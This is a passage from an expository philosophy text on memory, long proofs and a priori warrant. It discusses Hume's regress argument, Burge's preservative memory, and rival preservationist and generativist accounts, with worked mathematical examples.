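Endless lowering can also stop well short of zero if the reductions shrink fast enough. Start with a belief of strength 1 and multiply it by 1 − 1/k² for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on. The factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and 24/25, and the belief falls to 3/4, then 2/3, 5/8 and 3/5. Because 1 − 1/k² equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², most of the terms cancel when they are multiplied together, and what remains after the factor for k = N is:

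(N + 1) / 2N

At N = 100 this is 0.505. It keeps falling forever and never goes below 1/2.

### Defending the regress

Philosophers have mostly judged the Regress Argument harshly. In *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, Owen quotes David Stove, who called it "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". But it has had many defenders since the 1980s, and Millican discusses their main proposals.

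Robert Fogelin answers the point about shrinking reductions by suggesting that the chance of error never falls below some minimum. If every new doubt removed at least 1 percent of the remaining belief, less than 1 percent would be left after 500 doubts. Millican finds this reasonable, because people are very unlikely to be almost infallible when they judge their judgements of their judgements. But Fogelin's answer works only if each doubt does reduce the belief.

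Hume may have thought so because he had chains of testimony in mind, which he discusses earlier in the *Treatise*. Each retelling of a story is another chance to garble it, and after enough retellings a listener has no reason to believe or disbelieve it. But checking a proof is usually more like finding another witness to the same event. Someone who puts their solution back into the quadratic equation and finds that it works has new evidence that the solution is right.

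Other defenders say that the estimate stays the same while the margin of error around it grows, so a person who first puts their reliability at about 95 percent eventually has no idea what it is. Millican objects that Hume treats probabilities as definite degrees of belief, which leaves no room for such margins. The margin could also keep growing without becoming unlimited, since each addition might be smaller than the last.

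Whatever the arithmetic, Hume's argument still needs a reason to keep reassessing one's reasoning. William Morris argues that it would be arbitrary to assess one's reasoning and then refuse to assess the assessment. Millican replies that a further assessment is worthwhile only if there is evidence to base it on. Suppose someone is 95 percent confident in their solution to an equation, then learns that their past estimates of their reliability were 3 points too high. They should lower their confidence to 92 percent, though their solution stays the same. Almost nobody has a record of how well they correct such estimates, and there is no evidence for the next assessment after that. A person who doubts their solution does better to check the algebra than to keep reassessing their reliability.

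This seems right, and it fits the Uncertainty Argument, according to which people should go by their record. Schechter similarly thinks people should monitor their own reasoning only as much as is sensible given their limited abilities, since too much monitoring may introduce more errors than it removes.

A last group of defenders says that Hume was criticizing someone else's view. Donald Ainslie suggests that the target was a theory on which the mind inspects its own reasoning and decides each time whether to accept the result. If belief worked like that, the regress would destroy it, but people plainly still have beliefs. Millican finds this reading of Hume plausible, but it doesn't rescue the argument. People's failure to follow the regress counts against the theory only if reason requires them to follow it. Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748),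 where he advises people to advance by "timorous and sure steps" and to review their conclusions often. Millican infers that Hume had come to see that the argument failed.

### Why belief survives

In the *Treatise*, Hume says that he can find no mistake in the argument, but that nobody has ever sincerely accepted its conclusion. He thinks nature makes people judge, just as it makes them breathe and feel. He takes this as support for his theory that belief is a lively way of conceiving something, closer to feeling than to thinking.

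Hume also uses the theory to explain why the doubts lose their power. People can easily ask whether a calculation is right, and then how good they are at calculating. After that, he says, the mind's activity becomes "forc'd and unnatural", and the ideas grow faint. A doubt that takes so much effort to think barely affects belief, even if it is logically as good as the earlier ones. He compares this to a tragedy whose heroes are too witty, so that the audience is busy following their cleverness and feels nothing.

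Hume says that subtle reasoning convinces people less the more effort it takes to follow. Someone may therefore finish a difficult proof less convinced than they would be by an easy one, even if they are equally likely to have got both right. This loss of conviction comes from strain, and (1 − e)^n does not measure it. Hume's explanation also does not establish whether people are justified in holding the beliefs they are left with.

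### Fallible steps and forgotten steps

Descartes and Hume have different worries about long demonstrations. Descartes can doubt the triangle theorem only when he no longer has the proof in mind, whereas Hume's doubt applies while a person is attending to a step, because they might misapply a rule. Someone who could take in a sixty-page proof at a glance wouldn't need to remember any of it, but might still have made a mistake on one of the pages.

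Millican points out that Hume does not question memory here. Hume relies on it, because people must remember or record their past successes and failures to compare them. One could count misremembering a lemma as a mistake and include it in e. That would account for how often memory fails, but not for what entitles a person to use a lemma they remember correctly when they can no longer prove it.

Hume's advice also raises a problem for the view that mathematical knowledge is a priori, since people learn from experience how reliable they are. If a mathematician's warrant for a theorem includes their track record, it is not purely a priori, even while they have the whole proof in view. But the track record may not be part of the warrant, because a bad record can be a reason to doubt a proof without a good one being a reason to believe the theorem. Similarly, a fire alarm can be a reason to leave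 a building without its silence being a reason to be there.

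## Burge on memory that preserves justification

Tyler Burge thinks a person can know a theorem a priori even if they had to rely on memory to prove it. *Content Preservation* (Burge 1993) starts from the passage in the *Rules* where Descartes compares a long deduction to a chain. Descartes admitted that such deductions are more open to error than intuition, but he still thought they give certain knowledge. Burge writes "I lay aside certainty" but keeps the rest of the view, that the knowledge is demonstrative and a priori.

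Burge doesn't require a priori warrants to be certain, because he classifies warrants by where they come from rather than how secure they are. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, quote his definition, on which a warrant is a priori if its force is "in no way constituted or enhanced" by particular sense experiences or perceptual beliefs. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in their head and gets 408 has an a priori warrant for the answer. They could have made a mistake, and getting a different answer on a calculator would be a good reason to try again, but the warrant comes from their arithmetic.

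Hume's point that people make mistakes in proofs therefore does not refute Burge's claim. Locke's comparison of Newton with an eyewitness is harder to reconcile with it, because the comparison makes knowledge of a theorem depend partly on an event in the knower's life.

### Two ways to rely on memory

In a passage that Christensen and Kornblith quote, Burge replies that memory supplies "the propositions that serve as links in the demonstration itself". He holds that it does not normally add claims about the past to the demonstration. Memory preserves the propositions with their force, meaning the attitude the person took to them, so that the person can use them later. Burge calls this preservative memory. Substantive memory instead supplies a premise about the past or about memory itself.

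At step 6 of the proof about primes, a reader who uses memory preservatively reasons like this:

1. Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor.
2. N is a whole number greater than 1.
3. So N has a prime factor.

A reader who uses memory substantively needs a longer argument:

1. I remember proving that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor.
2. What I remember proving is usually true.
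3. So every whole number greater than 1 probably has a prime factor.
4. N is a whole number greater than 1.
5. So N probably has a prime factor.

The longer argument reaches only a probable conclusion, and it begins with two claims that a particular person knows about themselves from experience. Descartes's argument in the Fifth Meditation and Locke's argument about forgotten proofs both start with claims of this kind. The longer argument is also different for each reader, because "I" refers to a different person each time.

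Burge accepts that people sometimes argue like this, particularly when they have a special reason to doubt their memory, but he denies that they always have to.

Matthen's *Is Memory Preservation?* illustrates the point with the question of whether he ate enough fruit and vegetables yesterday. He remembers having a grilled tomato with his lunch. He could take as premises that he seems to remember the tomato and that what he seems to remember is probably true. But it might instead be a basic rule of reasoning that people may use what they seem to remember, just as rules of logic govern a proof without being among its premises. Some rules must work this way. If people had to add the rule for inferring Q from "P" and "if P then Q" as a premise before using it, they would need another rule to infer Q from the larger set of premises, and so on without end. Matthen accepts this part of Burge's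 view, although he thinks memory does more than preserve.

### Justification and entitlement

If the reader has no premise about memory, something else must give them the right to rely on it. Burge distinguishes two kinds of warrant. A justification, in his narrow sense, consists of reasons the person has, while an entitlement is a warrant the person need not understand or even have access to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* quotes him as holding that people are entitled, other things being equal, to rely on perception, memory, reasoning and the word of others.

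Perception is the clearest example. A four-year-old who sees a dog is entitled to believe there is a dog there if the belief comes from a natural perceptual ability that is working properly and is reliable in a suitable environment. The child does not need to know any of this or have the concept of a reliable ability. Burge thinks every warranted belief comes from some reliable ability, but that entitlement involves more than reliability.

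At step 6, the reader has both kinds of warrant. Their justification for believing that N has a prime factor is the argument from steps 1 and 5, which they understand. They are also entitled to rely on memory for those two steps. If someone asks why N has a prime factor, they can cite step 1 without adding that their memory is reliable, just as a person who reports a dog in the garden need not add that their eyes work.

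Entitlement also explains why the reader can forget the argument about smallest divisors and still be warranted in using step 1. McGrath says in *Memory and Epistemic Conservatism* that Burge most wants to avoid the result that people would need new reasons for a belief as soon as they forgot the old ones.

### If every use of memory needed a premise

Calling something an entitlement does not show that people have it. Burge's main argument for it is that reasoning would otherwise never be free of premises about memory:

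1. All reasoning takes time, so its later steps depend on memory for the earlier ones.
2. Memory can fail at any of those steps.
3. Suppose that whenever memory could fail, the justification has to include a premise about memory.
4. Then all reasoning would include premises about memory.
5. This is unacceptable, so the supposition is false.

Burge writes, "Any reasoning in time must use memory," but he denies that all reasoning must use premises about memory. The point applies to short proofs as well as long ones, since even the three-line argument about N takes a few seconds.

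Someone who doubts that any knowledge is a priori could accept line 4, but they would still have to explain how a person uses the premise about memory. Suppose the reader at step 6 begins with "I remember proving step 1". They have to keep this in mind while they think that what they remember proving is usually true. If keeping it in mind also requires a premise, they must add "I remember noting that I remember proving step 1", and keeping that in mind requires another premise. They would never reach the conclusion. The same would happen in reasoning about lunch or the weather, so even someone who thinks all knowledge is empirical has to accept that some memory works without premises.

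This regress shows that people need preservative memory in at least some cases, but it doesn't show how far that memory extends. A critic could accept it over spans of a few seconds and require premises for anything longer. A. K. Stout drew a similar line between retention and recollection in his reading of Descartes.

In *Interlocution, perception, and memory* (1997), Burge replied to Christensen and Kornblith, who doubt that the distinction between preservative and substantive memory can separate a priori from empirical warrant. As McGrath explains, Burge extends his claim from steps within an argument to retained beliefs in general. The person must have kept the belief but need not have reasoned without a break. On this view, someone who proves a lemma on Tuesday and uses it the following Monday is in the same position as someone who uses it at once, except that they are more likely to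 have misremembered it. This fits how people do mathematics, since a week later they still reason from the lemma and usually do not think about their own past.

Dokic (2001), in *Is Memory Purely Preservative?*, supports the broader claim with a remark by the philosopher Michael Dummett. Dummett says that an eyewitness's knowledge now is simply the knowledge they had at the time, "maintained in being". Dokic adds that if memory were a new source of knowledge, someone who saw a book on a table would acquire the same knowledge again every time they remembered the book, which seems absurd.

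### What step 6 takes from memory

The last step of the proof uses most of the earlier ones, and they do not all have the same force:

| Step | Content that returns at step 6 | Force | Original warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor | Asserted | The argument about smallest divisors |
| 2 | The list contains every prime | Supposed | None needed |
| 4 | No prime on the list divides N | Asserted, given step 2 | The remainder of 1 |
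| 5 | N is greater than 1 | Asserted, given step 2 | 2 is on the list |

Preservative memory has to keep track of these differences. If the reader remembered step 2 as something they had established, they would think they had proved two contradictory things, and would have no more reason to give up the list than to give up step 1. The proof works only if they remember that they assumed step 2 for the sake of argument.

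A reader may also have considered something without asserting or supposing it. For example, they might pause at step 4 and wonder whether multiplying the first few primes and adding 1 always gives a prime. They try it and get 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, all prime, but leave the question open. If they later remember the idea as proved, they will be relying on something false, because the first six primes give 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

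Dokic gives a general reason why force matters. People often remember a proposition but forget how they came by it. If memory kept only the proposition and not the fact that they believed it, then for all they know they might have come across it in a daydream. In his view, remembering a proposition that one has merely entertained does not turn it into knowledge.

When all this goes well, the warrant for the theorem comes from the arguments about divisors and remainders. Memory makes the results of those arguments available at step 6 but adds nothing to the warrant.

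### How bad memory can defeat a warrant

Evidence that memory has failed can still take a warrant away. Suppose a reader finishes step 5 and then learns that the pills they took that morning make people misremember what they have just read. They should go back to step 1. For Burge, this doesn't mean that their warrant had included the premise that their memory was working.

Burge rejects this inference. Begby, in a review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding*, explains that for Burge a person has a warrant only if certain empirical facts hold, such as the relevant abilities working properly, but these facts do not contribute to the warrant. Bezuidenhout (1998), in *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?*, describes Burge as claiming that the force of a remembered belief does not depend on the reliability of the process that preserved it. A better memory would not make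 the argument about smallest divisors any stronger, although a worse one might lose or garble its result.

On the opposite view, everything that could undermine a warrant must be a premise in it. Lack of oxygen gave the pilot in Adam Elga's example a reason to doubt a correct calculation, so people's knowledge that 2 + 2 = 4 would then rest on a premise about the air in the room. Few philosophers would accept that, and those who reject it need a reason to treat memory differently.

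One possible reason is that a proof depends on memory more than on, say, a diagram. Burge says that someone may need a diagram to grasp a theorem in geometry, although seeing it is no part of their warrant. Christensen and Kornblith point out that the proof would be just as good if the person had hallucinated the diagram. But a reader who only seemed to remember proving step 1 would lack a warrant for that step, which the proof needs, so memory does more than prompt a thought. The proof still doesn't need a premise about remembering step 1. On Burge's account, memory must have preserved the step, but the reader doesn't need evidence that it did.

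The reader's response to the news about the pills affects what kind of warrant they have. If they prove step 1 again, and the effect of the pills has worn off, their warrant is a priori as before. If they instead phone their doctor, learn that the pills were harmless and carry on for that reason, they are relying on a claim about their memory, which Burge counts as a substantive use of memory.

### Why the warrant has to stay the same

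Burge makes a stronger claim in "Memory and Persons" (2003). In a passage that Matthen quotes, he says that inference depends on presupposing that "a step invoked earlier can be reinvoked with unchanged warrant". A person who reuses a step to support a conclusion is already treating its warrant as intact, not adding another premise. Similarly, a chess player who moves a bishop presupposes that the rules have not changed in the last minute, but does not count this among the reasons for the move.

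According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge argues that reasoning over time would be impossible if people had to reacquire the warrant for a step whenever they used it. Suppose a reader's warrant for each step expires once their attention moves on, and step 6 requires both step 1 and step 4. While they prove step 1 again, their warrant for step 4 expires, and when they return to step 4, they lose step 1. However often they repeat the proofs, they can never use the two steps together.

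On this view, Locke's image of the mirrors is misleading about warrant, because a lemma is just as well supported after someone has used it thirty times.

Even if memory preserves the warrant for each step, the conclusion can still be doubtful, because a person might remember a thousand steps perfectly and have made a mistake in one of them. Burge's argument is about what happens to a step after someone has taken it, so it does not address Hume's worry about how likely people are to make a mistake in a long proof.

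### Burge on persons as lasting reasoners

"Memory and Persons" also addresses what kind of being can reason this way. It distinguishes three kinds of memory (the examples here are from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Experiential memory is remembering something from one's own perspective, such as blowing out the candles at one's fourteenth birthday party. Substantive content memory is recalling a fact, such as that the United States repeatedly tried to assassinate Fidel Castro. Purely preservative memory holds a thought and its warrant in place for later use. "Substantive" means something different here than in the 1993 paper, because a person can recall the fact about Castro without using any premise about their memory.

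Burge argues that acting on intentions, perceiving and inferring all depend on memories that mark what they represent as belonging to oneself. A dog may remember where its own bone is, not just where there is a bone. If someone intends to post a letter but a neighbour posts it first, the person has not carried out their intention. In inference, an earlier step can directly support a later one only if memory marks it as the reasoner's own. The mark affects the reasoning without being a premise in it, such as "I proved step 1", much as a photographer's position affects the whole picture without appearing in it.

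Burge uses this to argue against the view, usually traced to Locke, that memory explains what makes someone the same person over time. Joseph Butler objected that this view is circular, since people can remember only their own experiences. Derek Parfit and Sydney Shoemaker replied by introducing quasi-memory, which is just like memory except that it does not presuppose that the person who has it had the original experience. Burge answers that only a being with a mind could have quasi-memories, and that having a mind already requires memories marked as one's own. So he thinks that reasoning requires an individual who lasts from the earlier step to the later one, and that memory cannot explain what makes them the same individual over time.

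The argument about reasoning does not obviously establish this much. The example of the reader who keeps losing step 1 shows that a step must be preserved, with its warrant, to the end of a proof. A philosopher could agree and still say that the lasting reasoner is a series of suitably connected mental states.

Burge's change of mind about testimony is a better reason to think it matters who took the step. In 1993 he held that someone could know a theorem a priori by accepting a mathematician's word for it, because testimony carries a proposition between people much as memory carries it between times. Begby reports that Burge withdrew this claim in a postscript and said he had overestimated the analogy with preservative memory. If a friend proves step 1 and tells the reader, part of the reader's warrant is that the friend said so, which the reader knows by hearing it, whereas a reader who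 proved the step has a warrant that includes no such event.

### Referring back to an earlier thought

Burge says what preservative memory does, but not how a mind could do it. Lawlor (2002), in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, thinks a defence of Burge's view needs to specify a mechanism, because Christensen and Kornblith object that human memory reconstructs what it recalls. She proposes that a later thought can refer back to an earlier one, as a pronoun refers back to a name. Linguists call this anaphora. In "Euclid wrote a textbook, and he included this proof", the listener does not have to work out afresh who "he" is, because the word gets its reference from "Euclid".

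The letter N works in a similar way in the proof. Step 3 introduces it as the product of the listed primes plus 1, and the reader can use it at step 6 without recalling that description. The reader also doesn't need a premise that N is the same number as before. Such a premise would mention N as it appears at both steps, so the reader would already have to know which number it stood for at each.

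Burge makes a related point about self-knowledge, as Begby explains. A person who thinks "I believe that water quenches thirst" cannot misidentify that belief by confusing water with some other liquid, because the thought about the belief reuses the belief's content.

Lawlor treats referring back as a basic feature of how minds work, and she rejects the idea that the mind contains literal pronouns. Some philosophers think that people reason in an inner language of thought, with symbols arranged like words in sentences, and such a language could have its own word for "it". Lawlor also concludes that the analogy between memory and testimony has limits.

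Her proposal explains how a thought's content could return unchanged without the person having to identify it again. It is less clear that the proposal explains force, that is, whether the person asserted the thought or only supposed it. In "Suppose there is a largest prime; it must be odd", "it" refers back to a number that the speaker is only supposing to exist. If thoughts can refer back in the same way, something else has to keep track of the earlier thought's force.

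### Five conditions for reusing a step

The following five conditions summarize Burge's account of how a person can rely on an earlier step and keep the warrant they had for it. The wording is not his.

1. The step was warranted when the person took it. Someone who skimmed step 1 without following the argument does not gain a warrant by remembering it well.
2. Its content returns unchanged. "Every whole number has a prime factor" is very close to step 1, but it is false, because 1 has no prime factor.
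3. Its force returns. The person still treats the step as something they asserted, supposed or merely considered, whichever it was.
4. The person reuses it without a premise about the record, such as "I remember proving this" or "my notes say so".
5. The same reasoner took the step and reuses it.

A conclusion may lose its support if the original step was bad, or if its content or force has changed. Relying on a premise about one's notes or on another person's word does less damage. Checking careful notes may support the theorem better than trusting a hazy memory, but a warrant based on notes depends partly on experience. A person who meets all five conditions can still lose their warrant if they learn of a good reason to distrust their memory.

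## Objections to Burge and rival accounts of remembered belief

A mathematician is writing a ninety-page proof. On page 3 she shows that the sum of two odd squares is never a square. Every square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, and every odd square leaves 1, so the sum of two odd squares leaves 2 and cannot be a square. A month later, on page 90, she remembers this lemma and uses it, but she has forgotten the argument about remainders and doesn't reread it.

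On Burge's account, the argument about remainders still supports the lemma on page 90, because preservative memory has kept its warrant. This is preservationism, the view that a remembered belief keeps the warrant it started with unless something now counts against it. Preservationists often add that remembering a belief cannot by itself make it better supported than it was at the start, which could be called a no-gain rule. Two variations on the case help to separate the objections to Burge that threaten preservationism from those that threaten only the no-gain rule.

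In the fallacious version, she argued on page 3 that the sum of two odd squares is even and that no even number is a square, which overlooks 4 and 16. The lemma is true, but she never had a good reason to believe it. In the doubtful version, she gave the sound argument about remainders, but a colleague had wrongly told her that morning that someone had found a counterexample. She believed the lemma without checking this, and by page 90 she has forgotten both the conversation and the argument.

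### Identical minds with different pasts

Christensen and Kornblith, in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, describe Annie, who believes Pythagoras' theorem but has forgotten how she learned it. She may have seen a proof, taken a teacher's word for it, or heard it from another student after deciding that the student wasn't lying. She now remembers the theorem without relying on any premise about her memory. The question is whether her warrant is a priori.

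If her belief in the theorem is not a priori, even if she once proved it, then relying on memory can make a belief lose its a priori status, which Burge denies. If it is a priori however she learned the theorem, then so is her belief that she lives in Hinesburg, since she retains that belief in the same way. The remaining option is that its status depends on how she learned the theorem. Then two people could have all the same beliefs, reasons, abilities and memories today, but one would have an a priori warrant because she worked through a proof twenty years ago, and the other would have an empirical one because she trusted a student.

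Burge takes this last option, since his 1997 reply extends preservation to retained beliefs in general. The warrant Annie has now therefore depends on the warrant she started with. Christensen and Kornblith admit that this is not a decisive argument against him. It will mainly trouble internalists, who think that two people with the same mental life must be equally justified. Externalists, who think that other facts can matter too, may not object.

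Annie's case is a weak objection to Burge. "A priori" describes where a warrant came from, so whether a warrant is a priori naturally depends on the past. Similarly, whether a banknote is genuine depends on who printed it, even if nobody can tell it from a forgery. Annie's case also involves long-term retention. The mathematician has forgotten her argument too, but it is still on page 3, so it is clear where the lemma came from.

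McGrath gives an example that is harder to answer, about whether a person should keep a belief. A parent is told by their six-year-old son that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War, and believes him despite having good reason not to. Years later the parent has forgotten where the belief came from. It is false, so the parent doesn't know it. The parent also believes that there were three Punic Wars, has forgotten the source of that belief too, and can see no difference between the two. The no-gain rule implies that the parent should give up the belief about Hannibal and keep the other. McGrath thinks it is rational to keep both.

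A preservationist can answer that the person is blameless but not rational. People who don't know that the gambler's fallacy is a fallacy may be blameless when they expect tails after a run of heads, but they are still reasoning badly. McGrath replies that keeping the Hannibal belief is appropriate, not just excusable, given everything the person now has to go on. The gambler's case differs because the faulty reasoning is still there to notice.

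McGrath also suggests a compromise based on Burge's own treatment of testimony. Burge allows that a listener can be entitled to believe a speaker who had no warrant for what they said. He distinguishes the listener's own warrant from a larger body of warrant that includes the speaker's, and thinks that whether the listener gains knowledge depends on the larger body. If memory works the same way, the mathematician in the fallacious version is entitled to use her lemma on page 90 but does not know that the lemma is true.

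Burge argues against this compromise that reasoning over time presupposes that the warrant for an earlier step is unchanged. McGrath doubts that it does. An inference needs its premises to have some warrant when the person uses them, but it isn't clear why this must be the original warrant. He points out that a person asked about a result they established last week might say that they proved it then, but be unable to give the proof. Unlike the Hannibal case, this objection applies directly to reusing a step in an argument. Burge's example of a reader who keeps losing one lemma while re-proving another shows that some warrant has to last, but a new warrant that replaced the original as it faded would also be enough.

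Frise (2016), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, tests preservationism on a believer who has no past. Smith formed a justified belief a few weeks ago and has since forgotten the evidence. At noon today, a duplicate of Smith comes into existence with all the same beliefs, experiences and dispositions, including apparent memories of a life he never had. If the duplicate is not justified in holding Smith's belief, two identical minds differ in justification although the duplicate has made no mistake. If he is justified, preservationism cannot explain why, because he has no earlier warrant to preserve.

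A preservationist can reasonably say that something else justifies the duplicate's belief, since preservationists never claimed to describe the only way memory can support a belief. Frise answers that one theory might then cover both cases. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that being disposed to recall something as known is enough to justify believing it, and Smith and his duplicate share that disposition. This theory is simpler, but it has a drawback in mathematics. If a duplicate of the mathematician came into existence on page 90, the duplicate might sensibly use the lemma, but it would be strange to say that the duplicate had proved the theorem.

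### Doubts that disappear and doubts that arrive late

Lackey (2005), in *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, argues against the no-gain rule. She thinks a belief can become knowledge while a person merely remembers it. Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, retells her two main examples and replies to them.

Nora's college friends convince her that atheists are unreliable sources. Calvin, an atheist whom she has every reason to trust, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian. Caught off guard, she believes him. Years later she has forgotten her view about atheists but still remembers what Calvin told her. Lackey says that Nora did not at first know that Hitler was raised a Christian, because she had a reason to doubt Calvin, but that she knows it now.

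Arthur's aunt correctly tells him that the mayor takes bribes. The local media are covering this up by denying it everywhere, so Arthur would have had reason to doubt his aunt if he had followed the news as he should. Later the cover-up becomes public, but Arthur misses that too. Lackey thinks Arthur now knows about the bribes, although he has learned nothing new.

Senor replies that if forgotten evidence can go on supporting a belief, a forgotten doubt can go on undermining one. He compares Arthur to a man who buys a car without paying the sales tax. If the government repeals the tax two months later, that does not make the original purchase legitimate. By the same reasoning, the mathematician in the doubtful version still needs to do the check she skipped on page 3.

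His other reply is stronger, because it works even if Lackey is right about Nora and Arthur. He distinguishes prima facie justification, which is enough unless something counts against it, from justification overall. Calvin's word gave Nora prima facie justification from the beginning, but her prejudice counted against it. Forgetting the prejudice removed that obstacle without adding any new justification. Similarly, forgetting the colleague's report may leave the mathematician better justified on page 90, but any support she has for the lemma comes from the remainders.

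In a later reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lackey denies that forgotten evidence and forgotten doubts must have matching effects. She adds that people who know they are generally careful have some reason to trust a belief whose origin they have forgotten. This is plausible, but that reason comes from what they know about themselves, so her argument doesn't show that memory created it.

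Generativism is the view that memory can create warrant a belief did not have before. In another example used to support it, a witness stores a detail without noticing it and forms a belief about it only later. Tooming and Miyazono (2024), in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, doubt that memory creates warrant here, because seeing the event already gave the witness a reason to believe the detail. They do think memory creates warrant in some cases, when it fills in missing parts of an event in a way that no other process could. But they limit their argument to memories of experienced events and say it may not extend to remembered facts, such as lemmas.

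A person can also gain reason to doubt a source after forgetting that a belief came from it. In Frise's example, Brown formed a justified belief years ago by reading the textbook *United States History*. She remembers the fact but not the book. Today she learns that the book is mostly false. Brown's twin has the same mind and nearly the same history, but got the belief from a different textbook, *American History*. The twin also learns today that *United States History* is mostly false.

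If the discovery takes away Brown's justification, she loses it because of something that, as far as she can tell, has nothing to do with the belief, while her twin keeps hers. People forget most of their sources, so they would often lose justification this way without noticing. If Brown instead keeps her justification, a belief she based on the book years ago is still justified, although she could not justifiably base the same belief on the book today. Frise calls this grandfathering. Brown would also benefit from having forgotten her source, and many preservationists reject rival theories for letting people benefit from forgetting.

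Preservationists disagree about which side to take. They could soften the first option with McGrath's compromise, on which Brown's belief has lost the support that would have made it knowledge, but she is still rational to keep it. The problem is smallest in a written proof. If the mathematician had taken a formula on page 3 from an unreliable handbook, she could still find the citation on the page. Brown's case is therefore mainly about long-term beliefs whose sources nobody can trace.

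### When memory fails or rebuilds

In Frise's last dilemma, Black has a justified belief stored in memory. Someone asks him about it, and at noon he tries to recall it and fails. He doesn't even have the feeling that it is on the tip of his tongue. Has he lost any justification? Frise compares him with two people who have the same history but different luck at noon, one who recalls the fact vividly and one who recalls it only dimly:

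1. The person who recalls dimly is less justified than the person who recalls vividly.
2. If failing to recall costs Black nothing, he is as justified as the person who recalls vividly.
3. So Black, who cannot recall the fact at all, is more justified than the person who recalls it dimly.

This is hard to believe. But if failing to recall does reduce Black's justification, preservationists need to explain why. Frise thinks the best explanation is that justification from memory requires a disposition to recall, and Black now has reason to doubt that he has one. Preservationism would then depend on the same disposition as Conee and Feldman's simpler theory.

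Preservationists could reject line 1, since how easily a lemma comes to mind affects how confident a person feels but not how well they proved it. Frise objects that people's confidence follows ease of recall very closely, so if their justification did not, they would be systematically irrational. But they might just be badly calibrated, like someone who trusts a fluent speaker more than a hesitant one. The dilemma also barely affects the reuse of steps, because a mathematician who can't recall the lemma on page 90 has to turn back to page 3.

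Christensen and Kornblith raise a different worry, about how memory works when it succeeds. They say that a person's other beliefs influence what they take in, keep and retrieve, so memory doesn't just store beliefs passively. In their example, Sophie and Sam both believe that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Both originally had good reasons for this belief but have forgotten them. Each would have forgotten the fact too if it had not fitted in with their other beliefs about the Vikings. Sophie's other beliefs come from an excellent course. Most of Sam's come from a crackpot's book, which claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb and discovered the polio vaccine but doesn't mention Columbus.

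Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not. If they are right, a memory's warrant depends partly on the quality of the background beliefs that sustain it, even when the person never thinks about those beliefs. If those beliefs are empirical, the warrant is partly empirical, which would undermine Burge's claim that preservative memory adds nothing to a proof's warrant.

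One could reply that Sam is still justified, and that the book merely helps him remember. A student who remembers a date only because of a silly rhyme is no less justified for that. Christensen and Kornblith would say that Sam's belief is connected to the others by inference, whereas a rhyme supports nothing. But if Sam now bases his belief that the Vikings came first on the book's claims, he has changed his reasons, and memory is no longer just preserving the belief. If the claims only keep him from forgetting it, they help him in the same way as the rhyme helps the student, and they do not clearly affect his warrant.

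Christensen and Kornblith accept that a priori reasoning over time is possible in principle, and they do not claim that empirical beliefs sustain every memory of a mathematical fact. The mathematician might remember her lemma for a month partly because it fits sums she once tried on a calculator, such as 9 + 25 = 34 and 25 + 49 = 74. On their view, her warrant would then be partly empirical, though not necessarily weaker. When she uses a step a few seconds after proving it, her memory of it has had much less time to fade, so it needs less support from empirical beliefs.

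Matthen goes further and denies that beliefs survive in memory at all. He thinks that only a trace survives, and that the mind rebuilds the belief from it. While he was away from Vancouver, he believed that Rob Feenie was the chef at a restaurant called Lumière. When a friend told him that the restaurant had a new chef, he came to believe instead that Feenie used to be the chef, though he hadn't forgotten anything. Matthen argues that his memory must therefore have kept something from which he could form either belief, depending on what else he knew.

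Matthen thinks this applies to arithmetic too. People who remember that 7 + 5 = 12 also update it, but the update takes into account that arithmetic doesn't change. So he agrees with Burge that they need no premise about how reliable their memory is, but he thinks they need other information.

In mathematics, that information is what Locke relied on when he said that a theorem that was once true is always true. People can know this without any particular experience, so relying on it would not make the warrant for a lemma empirical. The greater danger is that the mind rebuilds the lemma incorrectly. A mathematician who proved that two odd squares never add up to a square might forget the word "odd" and believe that two squares never do, which is false because 9 + 16 = 25. But the mind can also rebuild a lemma without changing it, even if what it stores is unlike the lemma, just as an orchestra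 can play the same symphony every night from a silent score.

Matthen exempts short stretches of thought. He accepts that a temporary buffer holds the beginning of a sentence while a person finishes it, and perhaps a proof while they grasp it. He also says his view may be only a small correction to Burge's. His view barely changes Burge's account of a three-line inference, but a lemma from a month ago is outside any such buffer.

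### What else could support a remembered belief?

Evidentialists think that whether a belief is justified depends only on the person's evidence. For many remembered beliefs, this evidence cannot be about the subject itself. McGrath says that the little he knows about the Punic Wars hardly shows that there were exactly three. Many evidentialists therefore treat seeming to remember something as evidence for it, much as seeming to see a tree is evidence that there is a tree. On this view, the mathematician may use the lemma because she now seems to remember it.

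The comparison with seeing has limits. A fact remembered in the middle of an argument often comes with no special experience of remembering it, and people are justified in many beliefs they aren't thinking about at all. Evidentialists can reply that a person only has to be disposed to have the experience, but McGrath borrows a counterexample from Alvin Goldman. Someone may have forgotten their childhood phone number and yet feel certain of it as soon as another person reads it out. Before hearing it, they had the disposition but were not justified in believing that this was their number.

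Conservatives, including McGrath, think that already holding a belief is itself some reason to keep it. This explains, without appealing to any special experience, why it is rational to keep the belief about Hannibal. But it seems to make justification too easy, because someone who jumps to a conclusion would at once have a reason to stick with it. McGrath therefore adds that the reason lapses if the person could find the fault by ordinary thinking about what they already have in mind. The logician Gottlob Frege was rational to accept his Axiom V until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it, because finding that contradiction took brilliance. The gambler could find the mistake by ordinary thinking, and so has no such reason to keep the belief.

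This restriction has an odd effect in the fallacious version of the case. While the mathematician remembers arguing that no even number is a square, she has no good reason to keep the lemma, because she could easily think of the counterexample 4. Once she forgets the argument, she does have a good reason to keep it. McGrath accepts that forgetting can improve a person's position in this way, but that seems more acceptable for a stray belief about Hannibal than for a step in a proof.

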